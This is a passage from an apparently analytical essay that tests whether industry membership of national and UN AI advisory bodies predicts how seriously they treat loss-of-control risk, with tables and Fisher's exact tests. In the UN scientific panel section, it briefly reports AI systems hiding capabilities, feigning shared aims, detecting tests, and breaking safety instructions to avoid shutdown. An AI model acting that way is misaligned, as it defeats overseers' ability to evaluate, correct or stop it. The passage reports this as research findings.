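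*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports that 95% of strategies aim at economic competitiveness, while 80% of the strategies Faveri and Bhasin studied aim at AI leadership. The figures may differ because of how the goals are defined, since a country can want a more competitive economy without expecting to lead the world. On either figure, a commission that writes mostly about growth is typical, and its membership need not be the reason for that focus.

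The same priorities appear in countries with hardly any companies that train large models. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African strategies, reports that Nigeria ties AI to its hope of becoming a trillion-dollar economy and that Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varies by country and mostly concerns near-term harms, which the study attributes to a wish to catch up with richer countries. Local AI executives can hardly have kept loss of control out of these strategies, though foreign companies and consultants may have advised some of the governments.

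A country's political system is also a poor predictor of what its AI strategy says. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They grouped the United States with Bangladesh and Brazil, China with India and Japan, and France, Germany and Canada with Saudi Arabia.

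None of the eight themes is AI safety, so the groups don't directly measure how countries treat loss of control. Antoine and Chalmers add that the United States would have been in a different group if they had used its March 2026 legislative recommendations instead of its 2025 Action Plan. The US government had written two quite different texts because it needed them for different purposes, as Matt Clifford did in Britain.

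A smaller study, *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021), examined how governments argue by closely reading 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, including Cédric Villani's report and a speech by Emmanuel Macron. It found much the same argument in all four countries: AI is coming whatever anyone does, the nation must master it to stay competitive, and the outcome is uncertain, so leaders must act. The countries differ mainly in the society they hope AI will produce.

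Bareis and Katzenbach argue that political leaders can use fears as well as hopes. A bleak prospect, such as mass unemployment or an arms race, makes expensive or unpopular decisions easier to justify. A government may therefore mention a danger in its strategy mainly to win support for faster investment. Canada's government came close to this when it cited public fear of AI as an obstacle to adoption. Counting mentions of risk would not distinguish such a passage from an analysis of the risk.

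*Strategic AI Governance* (2024) summarises Radu's analysis of 12 national AI strategies published between 2016 and 2019. Radu concluded that governments preferred to combine political will and public money with the interests of industry. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that public and private actors set priorities together. If industry had this role in strategies generally, its involvement can't explain why some governments analysed a risk and others ignored it.

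### The one study that coded authorship

In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) recorded who produced each text. They collected 112 documents on AI ethics from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Two people separately scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing and 2 if it was discussed in substance. They then spent more than 40 hours meeting to settle their differences.

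| | Public bodies | Private companies | NGOs and universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 26 | 32 |
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Average score across all topics | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 14 | 46 |

Companies covered fewer topics than other authors, which gives critics of industry some support. But their documents were also much shorter, and they discussed the topics they did raise in about as much depth as everyone else. Artificial general intelligence and existential threats were among the least covered topics in the collection. Most authors who discussed them called such concerns uncertain or unrealistic, which would earn a 1 on the treatment scale.

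Public bodies also gave more weight to economic growth and unemployment than companies did, so officials evidently write about growth even without executives beside them. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the sectors may see their responsibilities differently, because governments answer to a whole population and companies to shareholders and customers.

The study can't show whether a commission's membership predicts how it treats risk, because Schiff and colleagues classified each document by the first organisation named as its author. A panel of executives reporting to a ministry would count as public. All the documents also predate ChatGPT. Testing the argument requires membership lists, and a few more commissions than the earlier comparisons covered.

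### Germany, India and Australia

The German parliament's study commission had 19 legislators and 19 outside experts. Roughly a third of the experts came from companies or trade associations, including SAP, the chipmaker Infineon and the digital industry association Bitkom. Only IBM's Andrea Martin worked for a company that counts as an AI developer. Developers held 3% of the 38 seats, and business as a whole held about 15%.

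The commission's final report, from October 2020, is nearly 800 pages long. Its working groups covered the economy, the state, health, work, mobility and the media, and concentrated on the specialised systems of the time. The report scores at most 1. Calculating the share of recommendations about competitiveness would mean little, because the members spread their recommendations across several sets of findings and the result would depend on how we divided them.

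India's government asked a committee to write guidelines on governing AI, which it published in November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the committee, and more than half of its ten members were officials. Kalika Bali worked for Microsoft's research lab in India and another member was a partner in a law firm, so developers held 10% of the seats and business as a whole held 20%. The wide count would add Debjani Ghosh, who led the software industry's association until 2024.

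Ravindran's committee listed loss of control among six kinds of risk. It suggested human checks at critical points, or automatic limits such as circuit breakers where people would be too slow to react. The guidelines score 2. Giving more weight to the remedies could justify a 3, but the passage is short and has little detail on how control might fail. Two of the six groups of recommendations (33%), those on infrastructure and skills, concern competitiveness.

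In 2024, Australia appointed 12 experts to advise on compulsory rules for high-risk AI. Most were academics, and none came from an AI developer. Their work can't be scored because the public text that followed, a set of ten proposed "guardrails", came from the industry department. One guardrail would require that people can step in and control a system, but the roster doesn't show who proposed it.

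A government can decide without a commission how much attention to give loss of control of AI. Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the centre that replaced the US AI Safety Institute concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. In both cases, officials made this decision before most of the staff started work.

### The United Nations' two panels

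In October 2023 the UN's secretary-general set up an advisory body on the international governance of AI. According to the United Nations, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from over 2,000 nominations. Three (8%) worked for AI developers: Mira Murati of OpenAI, James Manyika of Google and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. In all, seven (18%) came from business.

The advisory body had members on both sides of the argument about extreme risks. Zeng Yi and Jaan Tallinn take such risks seriously, while Virginia Dignum reportedly opposed discussing them in the EU's guidelines.

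The members describe the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) as a "majority consensus", the same phrase the French commission used. In their summary, they argue that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution", and they treat this as a reason for international governance. But people also lack full control over the outputs of a chatbot that makes mistakes, and the summary does not describe systems that people cannot stop. The report therefore scores a 1, though a 2 would be defensible because the members never dismissed the danger.

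Two of their seven recommendations (29%), a network for building skills and a global fund for AI, concern competitiveness. Including a borderline proposal on data would raise the share to 43%. The two recommendations were meant to help poorer countries catch up, but the measure does not distinguish this from backing national champions.

The first of the seven recommendations was to create an international scientific panel. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel.

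Judging by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, seven members (18%) work for companies. Four of them (10% of all members) work for AI developers: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sberbank, a Russian bank that trains its own language models. The biography of one Chinese member, Haitao Song, lists no employer.

Morse and colleagues had recommended keeping company employees off the committee that wrote the main report and defining risk broadly enough to include loss of control. The UN ignored the first suggestion, but the panel's members still counted loss of control as a risk. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that as systems gain more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly".

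The members explain that existing checks can miss a system that pretends to share its developers' aims or hides what it can do. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good result may not predict how they behave in use. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members also expect control to get harder if AI speeds up its own development, and cite reports that developers already use AI to generate 75% of their new code.

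The report scores 2. It could hardly have scored 3, because the General Assembly mandated work that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The members come close to a recommendation when they call for making human oversight a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about who can step in and reverse an action.

At least two of the panel's members had already worked on national texts that gave the risk much less attention. Joëlle Barral of Google sat on the French commission. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor in Tokyo, chaired Japan's AI Strategy Council, whose first discussion paper, in May 2023, listed seven risks, ranging from leaks of confidential data to unemployment, but not loss of control. Both now belong to a panel that treats that risk as serious and growing. They may not have changed their minds, since panel members agreed to the findings only broadly and had far more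 evidence than anyone had in 2023.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report does not explain how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. The published biographies partly support this objection, because they do not disclose shareholdings or consulting fees. But any undisclosed ties did not keep loss of control out of the report.

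### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had the mandate least concerned with economic growth. Its writers, mostly academics and non-profit researchers, only had to summarise research on the risks of general-purpose AI. In a section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems show early signs of the relevant behaviour but are not yet capable enough to cause a lasting loss of control. They add that experts disagree widely about how likely this is to change.

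The report also describes how, since the previous edition, models had become better at working on their own for long periods and at telling tests from real use. The second change makes reassuring test results less reliable. The report scores 2 and, like the UN panel's report, could hardly have scored 3.

Companies had little part even in commenting on this report. Of the 31 people named in the UK government's July 2025 notice about the report's advisory panel, two worked for companies, Sony in Japan and a telecommunications firm in Mexico. The report involved almost no executives and treated the risk carefully, which fits the membership argument and the mandate explanation equally well.

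### Fourteen bodies in one table

The table includes bodies with a known roster and a text that can be scored, and leaves out groups made up only of legislators or officials. China's TC260 is missing because its acknowledgements name organisations, not the people who served. Where a body produced several texts, the table gives the highest score. Canada's figures come from the government's summary and strategy, since the members' own reports have no scores.

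A body counts as having a safety researcher if at least one member had published or funded research on AI safety or extreme risks. The rule is broad enough to include Dario Amodei on the Homeland Security board, because he co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety in 2016, and Jack Clark on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), who has co-written safety papers at Anthropic. It also includes Eric Horvitz of Microsoft on the US security commission, who in 2009 helped to lead a scientific association's study of whether people might lose control of AI. It excludes Sam Ramadori in Canada, because he manages a safety laboratory but is not a researcher.

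| Body | Year | AI developers | All business | Safety researcher | Mandate | Treatment score | Competitiveness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | 2019 | 4% | 47% | Yes | Ethics guidelines | 1 | Not counted |
| German study commission | 2020 | 3% | About 15% | No | Broad | At most 1 | Not counted |
| US security commission | 2021 | 20% | At least 33% | Yes | Defence and security | 3 | Not counted |
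| Chinese governance committee | 2021 | 0% | 29% | Yes | Ethical norms | 1 | Not counted |
| US NAIAC | 2023 | 22% | 48% | Yes | General advice | 2 | Not counted |
| French commission | 2024 | 20% | 60% | No | Growth | 1 | 48–64% |
| US Homeland Security board | 2024 | 32% | 59% | Yes | Safe infrastructure | 1 | Not counted |
| US-China commission | 2024 | 0% | Under half | No | Competition with China | 0 | Not counted |
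| UN advisory body | 2024 | 8% | 18% | Yes | International governance | 1 | 29–43% |
| UK single adviser | 2025 | 0% | 100% | No | Growth | 0 | 70–98% |
| Canadian task force | 2025 | 4% | 57% | No | Growth | 0 | 64–91% |
| Indian committee | 2025 | 10% | 20% | No | Governance guidelines | 2 | 33% |
| UN scientific panel | 2026 | 10% | 18% | Yes | Scientific assessment | 2 | No recommendations |
| International AI Safety Report | 2026 | Near 0% | Near 0% | Yes | Scientific assessment of risk | 2 | No recommendations |

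Among the five bodies with a competitiveness share, the three with the highest shares (Britain, Canada and France) score 0, 0 and 1 for their treatment of loss of control. India and the UN advisory body score 2 and 1. More attention to growth seems to go with less attention to the risk, but five cases are very few, and the bodies' mandates could explain both.

### Testing each explanation

Small tables like this one can show strong patterns by luck. Suppose there were 12 bodies, six with many executives and six with few. If five of the six with few executives took loss of control seriously and only one of the other six did, the result would look decisive, but it could still be due to chance.

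Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, compares such a result with all the ways the scores could have fallen. Six high scores can be distributed among 12 bodies in 924 ways, and 74 of these produce a split at least as uneven as five against one, in either direction. The p-value is therefore 74/924, or 0.08, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%.

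In the real table, five of the 14 bodies score 2 or 3. For each possible explanation, the next table splits the 14 bodies into two groups and compares how many in each group have a high score.

| Explanation | First group | Second group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 8% of seats or more: 4 of 7 score high | 4% or less: 1 of 7 | 0.27 |
| All business | Majority: 0 of 4 | No majority: 5 of 10 | 0.22 |
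| Safety researcher | Present: 4 of 8 | Absent: 1 of 6 | 0.30 |
| Mandate | Growth or competition: 0 of 4 | Anything else: 5 of 10 | 0.22 |
| Date | 2025 or later: 3 of 5 | Earlier: 2 of 9 | 0.27 |

None of the five explanations is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Bodies with more AI developers were more likely to take the risk seriously, which is the opposite of what critics would expect. This could be a selection effect, since a government already thinking about advanced AI has more reason to invite the people who build it.

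The figures for business as a whole match what critics would predict, since none of the four bodies with a business majority scored above 1. But with only four such bodies, even a count of zero gives a p-value of 0.22, so no result could have settled the question in the critics' favor.

Grouping the bodies by mandate instead of membership gives exactly the same numbers, because three of the four bodies in each group are the same. France, Canada and Britain each had a business majority and a mandate to promote growth, so only the other two bodies can separate the two explanations. The Homeland Security board had a business majority but a mandate about safety, and it scored 1, which favours membership. The US-China commission scored 0 with a mandate about competition and no business majority, which favours the mandate.

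Changing one body's score changes these results a lot. The American security commission got its 3 for autonomous weapons and would get at most 1 for general AI. With the lower score, the split by developers becomes three of seven against one of seven, and the p-value rises from 0.27 to 0.56. If the commission keeps its 3 but the UN advisory body gets the more generous 2, the split becomes five of seven against one of seven, and the p-value falls to 0.10.

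Reclassifying a few members has a similar effect. Five members of the security commission clearly worked for companies, but Eric Schmidt and two commissioners with their own consultancies could also count as business, which would give business eight of the 15 seats. One of the five bodies with a business majority would then have a high score, compared with four of the other nine, and the p-value for business would rise from 0.22 to 0.58.

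The 14 bodies are also less independent of one another than the test assumes, so the sample contains less information than its size suggests. Four of them are American, and Bengio led the work on two of the five with high scores. Zeng sat on the Chinese committee and the UN advisory body, and Ravindran chaired India's committee before he joined the UN scientific panel.

A larger sample could detect a difference of the size found here. With 28 bodies in the same proportions, eight of 14 scoring high on one side and two of 14 on the other, the p-value would be just under 0.05. The extra cases could come from Faveri and Bhasin's 95 countries. Someone would have to find out who drafted each strategy and where they worked, then have two people score the texts, as Schiff and colleagues did, without showing them the rosters.
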